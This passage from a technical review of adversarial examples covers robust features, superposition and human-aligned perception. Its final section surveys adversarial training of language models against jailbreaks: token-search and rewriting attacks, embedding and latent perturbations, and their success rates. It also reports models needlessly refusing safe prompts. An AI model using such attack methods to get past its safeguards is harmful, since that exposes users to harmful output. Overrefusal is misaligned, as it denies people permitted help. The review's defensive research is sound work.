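- The constants are unknown, so a factor of ten either way would be no surprise.
- The law concerns the steepest slope anywhere, in L2, while robust accuracy at 8/255 depends on slopes near real images and on the margin.
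- Having enough weights is necessary for a smooth fit but doesn't produce one. Ordinary WideResNets are large enough by the smaller estimate, and they still have 0% robust accuracy.

The law covers only networks that memorise the noise in their labels, so it can stop applying when the training data is synthetic. With 300 million images, n × d is almost a trillion, and a network with 365 million weights would need a slope of at least 50 to fit them all. The most robust network on the ranking is about that size and learned from that many images, but its training used each synthetic image only once or twice, which left little opportunity to memorise the noise.

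## What the instability consists of: features, crowded representations and distance from human perception

The linear explanation and boundary tilting both concern the shape of the learned function. They leave open whether an adversarial change is meaningless noise that happens to mislead one network or a real clue to the wrong class that people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, distinguished between these possibilities by training a new network on images whose labels matched only the adversarial changes and testing it on ordinary photographs.

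### Training on the wrong labels

The experiment went as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, choose a new class and change the image slightly until the network answers with that class. A person still sees the original object.
3. Replace the image's label with the new class.
4. Train a second network from scratch on the relabelled images, and test it on unmodified test images with their correct labels.

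Ilyas and colleagues chose the new class at random in one version. In the other, they used a fixed rule, so that, for example, every cat became a "deer".

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the fixed rule, a network that learned what people see would score lower than that, because it would call every cat a deer and get almost every image wrong. The network scored 43.7%, so the faint changes towards "deer" taught it something that helps it recognise real photographs of deer. At least some adversarial changes therefore contain information about the classes.

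Ilyas and colleagues call the source of this information non-robust features. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, they define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, where x is an image and y is its label. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour a robust feature over an equally predictive non-robust one.

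This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer, since networks trained on similar data would learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

They then tried to remove the fragile features from the data. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until both produced nearly the same values in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. The altered image then had the training image's features that the robust network used, but its other features had no connection with the label. Ordinary training on these altered images produced a network with good accuracy and considerable robustness on the original test set. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in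 place of the robust one, the newly trained network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

This second experiment shows that a data set can pass robustness to a network trained on it, but creating that data set, like distilling from a robust teacher, required training a robust network first.

### Leaks, copies and bugs

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several experimental replies published in the journal *Distill*, Goh (2019) pointed out that pushing an image towards a random class might also slightly strengthen clues that people do use. When the labels are otherwise random, even a faint clue of this kind is informative. Goh trained a linear classifier limited to ten robust features. It reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set after training on the random-label images, so robust features account for some of the 63.3%. After training on the fixed-rule images it reached only 6.81%, which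 is worse than guessing, so leakage of robust features does not explain the fixed-rule result.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images that have not been adversarially changed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, used it to label the training images, and kept the 18,768 it got wrong, with their wrong labels. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace concluded that this was a form of distillation, in which the wrong labels carry information about how the first network works and the second network partly copies it. In a further test, a network trained on photographs of clothing labelled by a digit classifier recognised 91.04% of MNIST digits.

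Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied to each comment in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They answered Wallace that a network that copies another can do well on new photographs only if the features it copies are useful for them, which was their original claim. Still, the changed images might contain only a kind of fingerprint of the first network, which the second network could use to reconstruct the first.

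The best evidence against the fingerprint idea comes from another critic, Nakkiran (2019), who built adversarial examples that fool one network and no others in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Each step of the attack pushes the target network towards the wrong class while keeping ten separately trained networks on the correct one. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with PGD and with the new attack, both at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. In the table, "correct labels" is the share of test images that the second network assigned to their true class, and "shifted labels" is the share it assigned to the class the rule would give them.

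| Attack | Fools the target | Fools a new network | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Both attacks made the first network give the new label almost every time, so both sets of images should have worked if matching that network's answers were enough to copy it. But the second network, when trained on the images from Nakkiran's attack, learned only what a person would have learned from them, which was to label cats as "deer".

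These results also prove that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran gave an even simpler case, in which every image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet18 was trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of them, and a change of 0.01 was then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one epoch, before it began to memorise the wrong labels.

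Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results and said they had never claimed that features cause every adversarial example. They argue that fixing the bugs would still leave the examples that come from features. How much a network prefers fragile features is less certain. In Nakkiran's repeat with PGD, the second network followed the visible object more often than the hidden change (40.4% against 23.7%). With a large L2 budget, it followed the hidden change more often (33.2% against 27.3%).

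People may be able to see some of the clues too. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer had given to an adversarial image. For most of the images, they picked the computer's label at a rate well above chance.

### How training weighs a fragile feature

Ilyas and colleagues analysed a case with two classes, each a Gaussian cloud of points. If the input values vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each value by its average divided by its variance.

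Suppose an input has two values. The first averages +1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only +0.02 or −0.02, but its standard deviation is 0.01, so it predicts the class more reliably. A classifier that gives the two values weights of 1 and 200 is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can move the input by an L2 distance of 0.04 reduces its accuracy to about 9%, almost entirely by changing the second value.

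Robust training has the same effect as overstating the variance. It replaces each variance σ² with

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √( σ²/λ + σ⁴/4 )

where λ depends on the attacker's budget. If 1/λ is 0.1, the two variances become about 1.19 and 0.103, and the weights fall to 0.84 and 0.19. The classifier is now right 84% of the time on clean inputs and 83% under the same attack. It has almost given up the better feature because an attacker can reverse it too cheaply.

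### More features than dimensions

The features account attributes the weakness to the data, while another explanation, superposition, attributes it to how the network stores what it has learned. A layer with n units turns an image into a point in n dimensions, and researchers often treat each feature as a direction in that space. At most n directions can be at right angles to one another. A network can store more than n features if their directions overlap slightly, which does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

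The cost is interference. If every feature direction v has length 1 and feature i is active with strength aᵢ, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

Suppose 200 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.05. Activating one of them with strength 0.05 adds a negligible 0.0025 to the reading of feature j, but an attacker who activates all 200 at that strength adds 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this with toy networks that are trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. The rarer each feature is in the data, the more features such a network packs into each dimension. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks with features present 10% to 100% of the time, and attacked each network with an input change a tenth as long as the average input.

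Attacks did more damage to networks with more features per dimension, except that the damage dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and the average overlap was about twice as large in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

In these toy networks, changing superposition changes robustness, and vice versa. One weakness is that making features rarer also changes the data used to measure the damage, but the adversarially trained networks saw the same data as the ordinary ones and fit the same trend. Another is that the toy networks have no classes, so an attack succeeds by increasing the reconstruction error, which is a looser test than changing a classifier's answer.

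Nobody knows how to adjust superposition directly in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse. They took ResNet18 networks that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet at several L2 budgets. On each they trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's values by combining a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Using the same number of directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the values of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

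That doesn't establish which change came first. Robust training may make a network drop fragile features, as in the Gaussian example, and storing fewer features would then reduce superposition as a side effect. More directly, PGD images activated an average of 351 dictionary directions in the network's last stage, compared with 126 for clean images and only 128 for FGSM images.

### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

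If interference causes adversarial examples, the overlaps between features should predict what an attack looks like. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task. Each class has its own group of input numbers, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. Recomputing the sums after an attack shows whether the correct label has changed.

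The network passes the input through a narrow linear layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. If W is the matrix that maps inputs into this layer and wⱼ is the direction for class j, the best L2 attack from class j to class k is proportional to

Wᵀ (wₖ − wⱼ)

The attack therefore also changes the inputs of classes unrelated to j or k, in proportion to their overlap with the difference between the two. The changes PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula. That agreement is nearly guaranteed, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of class k's lead over class j. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, which is stronger evidence.

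Stevinson and colleagues also used the task to study how often attacks transfer between networks trained from different random starts. With seven classes in two dimensions, only 5% of attacks transferred when the input values were independent, because each network arranged the classes differently. When correlations in the data forced the classes into the same circular order in every network, 98% transferred.

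They then inserted a narrow layer just before the outputs of vision transformers trained on photographs. They measured how much each attack moved the scores of the uninvolved classes and compared this with what the overlaps predicted. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Strong weight decay had a similar effect in networks without a narrow layer. As it reduced the number of dimensions the networks actually used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

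Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but not necessary. Judging by their figures, overlap between classes is probably a minor factor in typical CIFAR-10 networks, which have hundreds of dimensions for ten classes and still have about 0% robust accuracy. Overlap between features in earlier layers could matter more, but it is harder to study because nobody knows in advance what those features are.

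### When adversarial training adds features

If superposition were the main cause, adversarial training should always reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it doesn't. They also used sparse autoencoders, but they counted features instead of measuring reconstruction error. If pᵢ is feature i's share of all the activation in a layer, the effective number of features is

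F = exp( −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one of the four has 97% of the activation and the others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. On toy networks with known features, this measure correlated with the true amount at 0.94.

The experiments used PGD training on networks of many sizes, with images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). On problems with two classes, adversarial training increased the effective number of features, sometimes doubling it. With ten classes the number often fell, by up to 60%. Network size also mattered on MNIST, where networks with a single layer of 8 units lost features, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost features and later layers gained many.

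Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity adds features as a defence, while one short of capacity has to drop some. This is compatible with Gorton and Lewis's result, because ImageNet is a hard task for a network as small as ResNet18, but it contradicts the simple claim that less superposition means more robustness. A weaker claim could still hold, because F counts features without measuring the angles between them. Gorton and Lewis noticed that their robust toy networks resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would suggest, and proposed that some arrangements of features are safer than others.

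### The set of images a network calls a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at all the images that a network places in a class rather than at features. They define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of all possible images to which it gives a "cat" probability above 0.9. To sample from this set, they start with an image of random noise and follow the gradient that raises the "cat" probability until it passes 0.9.

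They measure the size of the set mainly with the participation ratio. From many samples, they compute the variance λⱼ along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and then

(Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. If they vary in only two directions, with variances of 9 and 1, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because 90% of the variance is in one direction.

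The second measure estimates the number of dimensions, d, from the distances between samples. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest sample by the distance to the nearest. The median of this ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 1.035 for 20 dimensions and 1.0014 for 500. When d is large, the method needs an impractical number of samples and underestimates d.

| CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
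|---|---|---|
| Real photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks tested | about 250 | about 150 |

The ordinary network's set therefore spreads in almost all of the 3,072 possible directions. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the figure was more than 130,000 out of 150,528 directions, compared with about 20 for photographs. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, it was about 135,000, both for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

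Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set this large must pass close to every image, so a small change is always enough to enter it. Their illustration replaces the set with an ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random among images with D values between 0 and 1. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max( 0, √(d/6) − R )²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The 6 comes from the difference between two random values from 0 to 1, which has a variance of 1/6. In each of the D − d directions that the ellipsoid lacks, the whole difference remains. In the other d directions the difference has a length of about √(d/6), and the ellipsoid covers the part up to R. In their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a set with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072.

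The radius matters as much as the dimension, though. With d = 3,072 and R = 1, the formula gives a squared distance of about 468, which is hardly closer than a thin set would be. Even the simulated distance of √50, or about 7.1, is about four times the largest L2 length a perturbation can have under a budget of 8/255. The ellipsoid shows how large sets can be near everything, but it doesn't by itself explain adversarial examples at the usual budget.

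### What the correlation proves

Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The more robust a network was, the lower the dimension of its sets and the further those sets were from random noise. Nobody had trained these networks to reduce the dimension, so the pattern is a successful prediction. The same pattern appeared in ImageNet networks.

The correlation between participation ratio and robust accuracy is much weaker evidence that high dimension causes adversarial examples, partly because of how the sampling works. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. A tiny change is enough to make an ordinary network classify noise as a cat, so the final samples are still almost the same noise, and their participation ratio must be near 3,072. With a robust network, the sampler has to move much further and add patterns that the samples share, which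 lowers the ratio. The measurement is therefore a kind of adversarial attack that starts from noise instead of a photograph. Salvatore and colleagues found that the distances from noise and from photographs are closely correlated, so we would expect the ratio to correlate with robust accuracy whether or not dimension is the cause.

The word "dimension" can also mislead, because the set of images that get a "cat" probability above 0.9 strictly has all 3,072 dimensions for any network, while the participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread. The set has every dimension because a network's probabilities change continuously, so if one image is in the set, every image close enough to it is too. The set of images that people see as cats also has all 3,072 dimensions, since faint noise in any direction doesn't stop them seeing the cat in a photograph. People also recognise drawings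 of cats, so a collection of photographs understates the range of images they would accept.

The 0.9 threshold also affects networks differently. Robust networks usually assign only 60–70% confidence to the test photographs they classify correctly, so their measured sets leave out typical photographs, while ordinary networks' sets include most of them. A direct test of the theory would be to train a network to have smaller sets and see whether its robust accuracy rises.

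### Gradients and images that people can recognise

The samples from ordinary networks look like noise, and so do those from a network with 43.21% robust accuracy. For a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the samples for the classes with the smallest sets were recognisable as a horse, a dog and a deer, although the search started from noise and used only the classifier's gradient. Those sets had participation ratios between 80 and 140.

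This fits what Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues observed in 2018. The input gradient looks like noise in an ordinary network, but in an adversarially trained one it tends to follow the parts of the picture that matter to people. The two-value Gaussian example shows why this could happen. The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, and the line from one class centre to the other points along (1, 0.02). The ordinary weights of 1 and 200 have a cosine similarity of only 0.025 with that line, so following the gradient mostly changes the fragile value. The robust weights have a similarity of 0.98, so following the gradient makes the input look like the other class. Ilyas and colleagues proved a general version of this for the worst choice of class centres.

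Other evidence comes from experiments on people and monkeys. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which researchers altered images to control the outputs of robust networks. The altered images also changed what people reported seeing and how neurons in monkeys' visual cortex responded. In a 2020 study with MNIST and CIFAR-10, when a robust network and an ordinary one classified an image differently, people mostly agreed with the robust network's label.

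### Images that divide robust classifiers

Sharing some sensitivities with people doesn't mean drawing the line between classes in the same place. Reznik and colleagues tested this with four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, whose accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. For each pair of classifiers, they searched for images that one confidently put in class A and the other in class B, by minimising

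−log p₁(A) − log p₂(B)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from the two classifiers. They searched among the images that a generator called BigGAN can produce, so the results contain object-like shapes instead of noise. With six pairs of classifiers, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images for each combination, this gave 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 of them by choosing between the two classes, and every image got ten judgments.

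Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images made with it, which is about chance. People's answers matched the majority view of the other participants at least 85% of the time, so the images were not simply unclear.

The near-chance scores follow largely from the design. The two classifiers disagree on every image, and the person has to choose one of their two answers, so exactly one classifier matches the person each time. Each classifier was tested on the same number of images, so the four scores must average 50%, however good or bad the classifiers are. Reznik and colleagues correctly reply that a single classifier could still have scored well. In their simulations, one that judged images as people do reached 85.5–87.9%, but the other three would then have averaged about 38%. The four scores show that none of these classifiers is much closer to people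 than the others.

A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers from RobustBench that were not used to make the images. Their answers matched an individual person's 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so the classifiers' margin above chance was a little over half that of people. The best of the 17 reached 73.2%.

Even this comparison uses images chosen because two robust classifiers disagreed about them. Similar classifiers probably share some errors, so the gap on ordinary photographs is likely smaller. The study also included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought these classifiers closer to people or further away.

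Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people noticeably more often. Adversarial training at 4/255 controls a network's answers only very close to real photographs, and the generated images lie well outside that region. People still classify these images consistently, but the training does not determine where a network's boundaries fall among them. Reznik and colleagues suggest classifiers that also learn what images of each class look like. Such classifiers matched human judgments better on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but nobody has yet tested them in this way on ImageNet.

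## Adversarial training in language and vision-language models

A large language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and generates its answer one token at a time. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. In a jailbreak, an attacker rewrites or extends such a request until the model answers it.

Min-max training doesn't carry over directly because text is made of discrete tokens, and an attack can't move "cat" slightly towards "dog". As *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) points out, splitting text into tokens isn't differentiable, so an attack can't simply follow a gradient to a better prompt. It has to try candidates, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to append 20 tokens.

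Text also has no agreed measure of a small change. Counting changed tokens doesn't track meaning, since deleting the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while translating the sentence changes every token and keeps the meaning. Researchers therefore work with several sets of permitted changes, such as all texts with a fixed number of added tokens or all rewordings of a request, but none of these has a natural limit like the 8/255 used for image pixels.

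Language models also fail in a different way from classifiers. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) contrasts label invariance, the usual goal for classifiers, with output safety. A safe model must not produce harmful content, whatever prompt it receives. A model that refuses everything meets this standard, so a robustness figure means little without a measure of how many harmless requests the model still answers. The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. The measured rate is only a lower limit on the true rate.

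### Training on perturbed embeddings

A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers that it looks up in a table. Every later operation is differentiable. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, therefore perturbed the embeddings instead of the tokens. Their method, CAT, minimises

average of [ log p(harmful answer | E(x) + δ\*) − log p(refusal | E(x) + δ\*) ] − average of log p(good answer | ordinary prompt)

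Here E(x) is the list of embeddings for a harmful request x. The perturbation δ\* moves each embedding by at most ε in L2 and makes the harmful answer as probable as possible. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 64 examples, about one in eight of them a harmful request paired with a harmful answer and the refusal "Sorry, I can't do that." The rest are ordinary conversations.
2. With the weights fixed, take ten gradient steps on the embeddings of each harmful request to raise the probability of the harmful answer, staying within ε.
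3. At the perturbed embeddings, update the weights to make the harmful answer less likely and the refusal more likely. The same update makes the good answers to the ordinary prompts more likely.

Suppose the perturbed request gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.2 and the refusal 0.05. The bracketed term is then ln(0.2/0.05), or about 1.4. If training changes the probabilities to 0.02 and 0.6, the term falls to about −3.4. It has no lower limit, because the logarithm of the harmful answer's probability keeps falling as that probability approaches zero. In early experiments this term tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering harmless requests, so Xhonneux and colleagues added cut-offs.

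Their second method, CAPO, does not need ordinary conversations as training data. It compares the model with its original version and targets a fixed increase in the ratio of refusal probability to harmful-answer probability. At the usual setting, the loss is lowest when this ratio is about 7.4 times the original model's ratio on the unperturbed request.

CAT only approximates a min-max problem, because its attack maximises the probability of the harmful answer, while the training loss also depends on the probability of the refusal.

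### Training on perturbed activations

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed a model's deeper internal representations as well as its embeddings. They expected deeper layers to represent more abstract features, so that one perturbation there might stand in for many different prompts.

For Llama-2, the attack perturbs the activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate L2 limit for each layer, and only at the prompt's token positions. It uses the training loss with the harmful answer and the refusal swapped. A later implementation, in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), takes 16 PGD steps to find each perturbation and then updates the weights four times.

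### What the 2024 experiments found

The main attraction of CAT and CAPO was that they required much less computation than the earlier method R2D2. R2D2 searched for actual tokens during training, which took 2,570 forward and backward passes per adversarial example, compared with 20 for CAT. Over a whole training run, R2D2 used about 700 times as many passes as CAT and 300 times as many as CAPO.

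Xhonneux and colleagues tested the trained models on 40 harmful requests. In the table, "token search" is an attack that optimises tokens added to the request, and in "rewriting", another language model rewords the request. The last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model and training | Token search | Rewriting | Harmless, answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
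| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, embeddings | 5% | 10% | 99% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% |

(For rewriting against R2D2, the paper also gives a figure of 40%.) Training on embeddings made every model much harder to attack by token search, even though training included no added tokens. The perturbations caused this. On Gemma, a smaller model, CAPO lowered the success of token search by only 2.5 points without perturbations, but by 62.5 points with even a one-step perturbation. Protection against rewriting was less reliable. With CAT, Mistral-7B gained little and Phi-3-Mini gained nothing.

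The harmless requests were easy, such as "Tell me a story". The R2D2 model refused that request but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", because it had learned in training to refuse the blunt phrasing common in the harmful data. The CAT model had a milder form of the same problem. The original Zephyr refused none of 5,700 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the CAT version refused 217 and the R2D2 version refused 308.

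Sheshadri and colleagues combined refusal training with perturbations of both embeddings and deeper activations. On Llama-3-8B, this reduced the success rate of rewriting attacks from 14.3% with refusal training alone to 3.3%, and that of token-search attacks from 3.9% to 0.9%. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. They didn't test Llama-3 with perturbed embeddings alone, so the result doesn't show how much perturbing the deeper activations contributed.

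### Does stability in embedding space carry over to wording?

The geometry of embeddings gives little reason to expect that stability under small embedding perturbations will carry over to changes in the text. For Zephyr-7B, the perturbation budget ε was 7.5% of the average length of a token embedding. Two embeddings of average length at right angles are about 1.41 times that length apart, which is 19 times the budget. A model could therefore be stable everywhere within the budget and still respond differently when a single word changes. Added tokens are also outside the permitted set of perturbations, because they make the prompt longer. *MixAT* (2025) notes that most perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text.

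Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, prove that training on perturbed embeddings gives a simplified model some robustness to attacks on its prompt. The model is a linear transformer that learns a regression task from examples in the prompt, some of which the attacker alters. Their upper bound on the model's error under attack falls as larger embedding perturbations are allowed in training.

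The bound also depends on how much the embedding table stretches its inputs. If the table at most doubles distances, an input change of 0.25 moves an embedding by at most 0.5, so training with a budget of 0.5 covers it. A table that stretches some directions much more than others gives a weaker bound. Fu and Wang therefore penalise uneven stretching, and report a better balance between robustness and usefulness on six real language models. The theory explains this result only loosely, because inputs in the simplified model, unlike words, can change by any small amount.

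The experiments show partial carry-over. *MixAT* compared training Zephyr-7B on perturbed embeddings, on rewordings, and on a combination that first rewords the request and then perturbs the embeddings of the new text. "Any attack" counts a request as broken if at least one attempted attack succeeds. XSTest consists of safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process.

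| Training | Rewordings | Token search | Any attack | XSTest, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 40% | 5% | 70% | 50.8% |
| Rewordings | 2.5% | 55% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Both, on separate examples | 2.5% | 10% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| Both, combined (MixAT) | 0% | 12.5% | 15% | 74.0% |

Each kind of training mostly fixes the weaknesses that the other leaves. Perturbing the reworded text also worked better than alternating between the two kinds of example, and the model refused far fewer safe prompts.

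Hu and colleagues found the same pattern with a different source of rewordings. They argue that a fixed set of harmful requests covers too little of natural language, which leaves models vulnerable to simple changes such as putting a request in the past tense or translating it. Their method, DAT, uses a diffusion language model to generate varied prompts that fit a given harmful answer, then applies CAT to them. Synthetic images similarly improved robust image classifiers.

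On Llama-3-8B, prompts generated this way succeeded on 88% of requests after CAT and 94% after latent adversarial training. Training on generated prompts without perturbing them lowered their success rate to 23%, but another attack, which makes random variations of a request, then succeeded on 88%. After DAT, the two attacks succeeded on 32% and 0% of requests. Increasing the number of generated prompts per harmful behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of new prompts from 54% to 22%.

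Robustness to perturbed embeddings therefore carries over well to attacks that optimise tokens but poorly to natural rewordings. The limit on the size of embedding perturbations is best seen as a training tool, not as a definition of which texts are close together. Hu and colleagues dropped this limit and restricted only the number of attack steps.

### Results from late 2026

Two methods from October 2026 improve on DAT in the tests reported in their papers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that searching for one fixed harmful answer produces perturbations that are too alike. They add 64 directions to the activations at layer 10 and record the average shift that each causes at layer 20. The search maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix of shifts, which favours shifts that are both large and different. For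 example, two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 2 if they are at right angles and about 1.41 if they are identical.

Chen and colleagues measured harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. Qwen2.5-7B's average score over seven attacks was 29.4 originally, 10.2 after targeted latent training, 8.7 after DAT and 4.1 with the new method. Average accuracy on general tests fell from 79.4% to 76.8%. They acknowledge that adding vectors explores only straight-line directions around the model's activations, while real jailbreaks probably have a more complicated structure.

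*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) reweights the adversarial examples so that training concentrates on the harder ones.

The method with the lowest attack success goes back to using real text. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) uses two copies of the same model. The student receives an attacked request and writes an answer. The teacher, whose weights are frozen, receives the original request, which it normally refuses. At every position in the student's answer, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. This resembles the robust distillation of image classifiers, except that the teacher doesn't need to be robust, because it never receives the attack.

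Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested this method, ASD, on 100 harmful requests that they had not used in training:

| Model and training | Any attack | XSTest, answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 44% | 50.0% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASD | 14% | 31.2% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT then ASD | 1% | 35.2% | 75.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 100% | 80.0% | 63.8% |
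| Llama-3-8B, latent training | 96% | 52.8% | 61.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 47% | 42.4% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, ASD | 8% | 44.0% | 63.3% |

ASD also recovers better than DAT when an answer has begun to comply with a harmful request. DAT trains mainly on one refusal sentence, and its Qwen model gave the same reply in 99.66% of 100,000 answers to harmful requests. When the first eight tokens of an answer already complied, the DAT model no longer refused directly and mostly produced broken text, while the ASD model still switched to refusing in a substantial share of cases.

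A theorem helps explain the difference. Let K be the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's distributions over continuations from a given point in an answer. Their probabilities of going on to refuse differ by at most √(K/2). If K is 0.02, the gap is at most 10 percentage points. This bound helps only if the teacher itself would go on to refuse from that point. The loss ASD uses in practice is also a simplified version of K.

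The success rates depend heavily on who ran the attacks. Hu and colleagues reported that at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests to their Qwen model, but Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured 44% on the released version. Most of the difference came from rewriting the requests, which succeeded on 0% of them in the first test and 35% in the second. Adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences, so the newest success rates may also rise. All these models are small by current standards, with at most 14 billion weights.

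### The cost in needless refusals

Adversarial training mostly preserves a model's general knowledge, but it makes the model refuse more safe prompts, a change that multiple-choice tests largely miss. In the table above, ASD lowers Qwen's MMLU score by less than a point, yet the trained model answers only 31.2% of the safe XSTest prompts. It refuses 68% of prompts containing a harmless word with a dangerous second meaning, compared with 8% for the original model.

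Adversarial training can make a model refuse safe prompts, but also training it on ordinary prompts reduces this effect. After one round of ASD, Llama-3-8B answered 75.6% of prompts in XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, if training also kept its answers to ordinary prompts close to the original model's. Otherwise it answered none. Chen and colleagues measured refusals on OR-Bench, a similar set. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from 5.6% to 12.5% with their method, 15.4% with DAT and 21.5% with targeted latent training. They trained on other OR-Bench prompts, so their method's refusal rate may be higher on other benchmarks.

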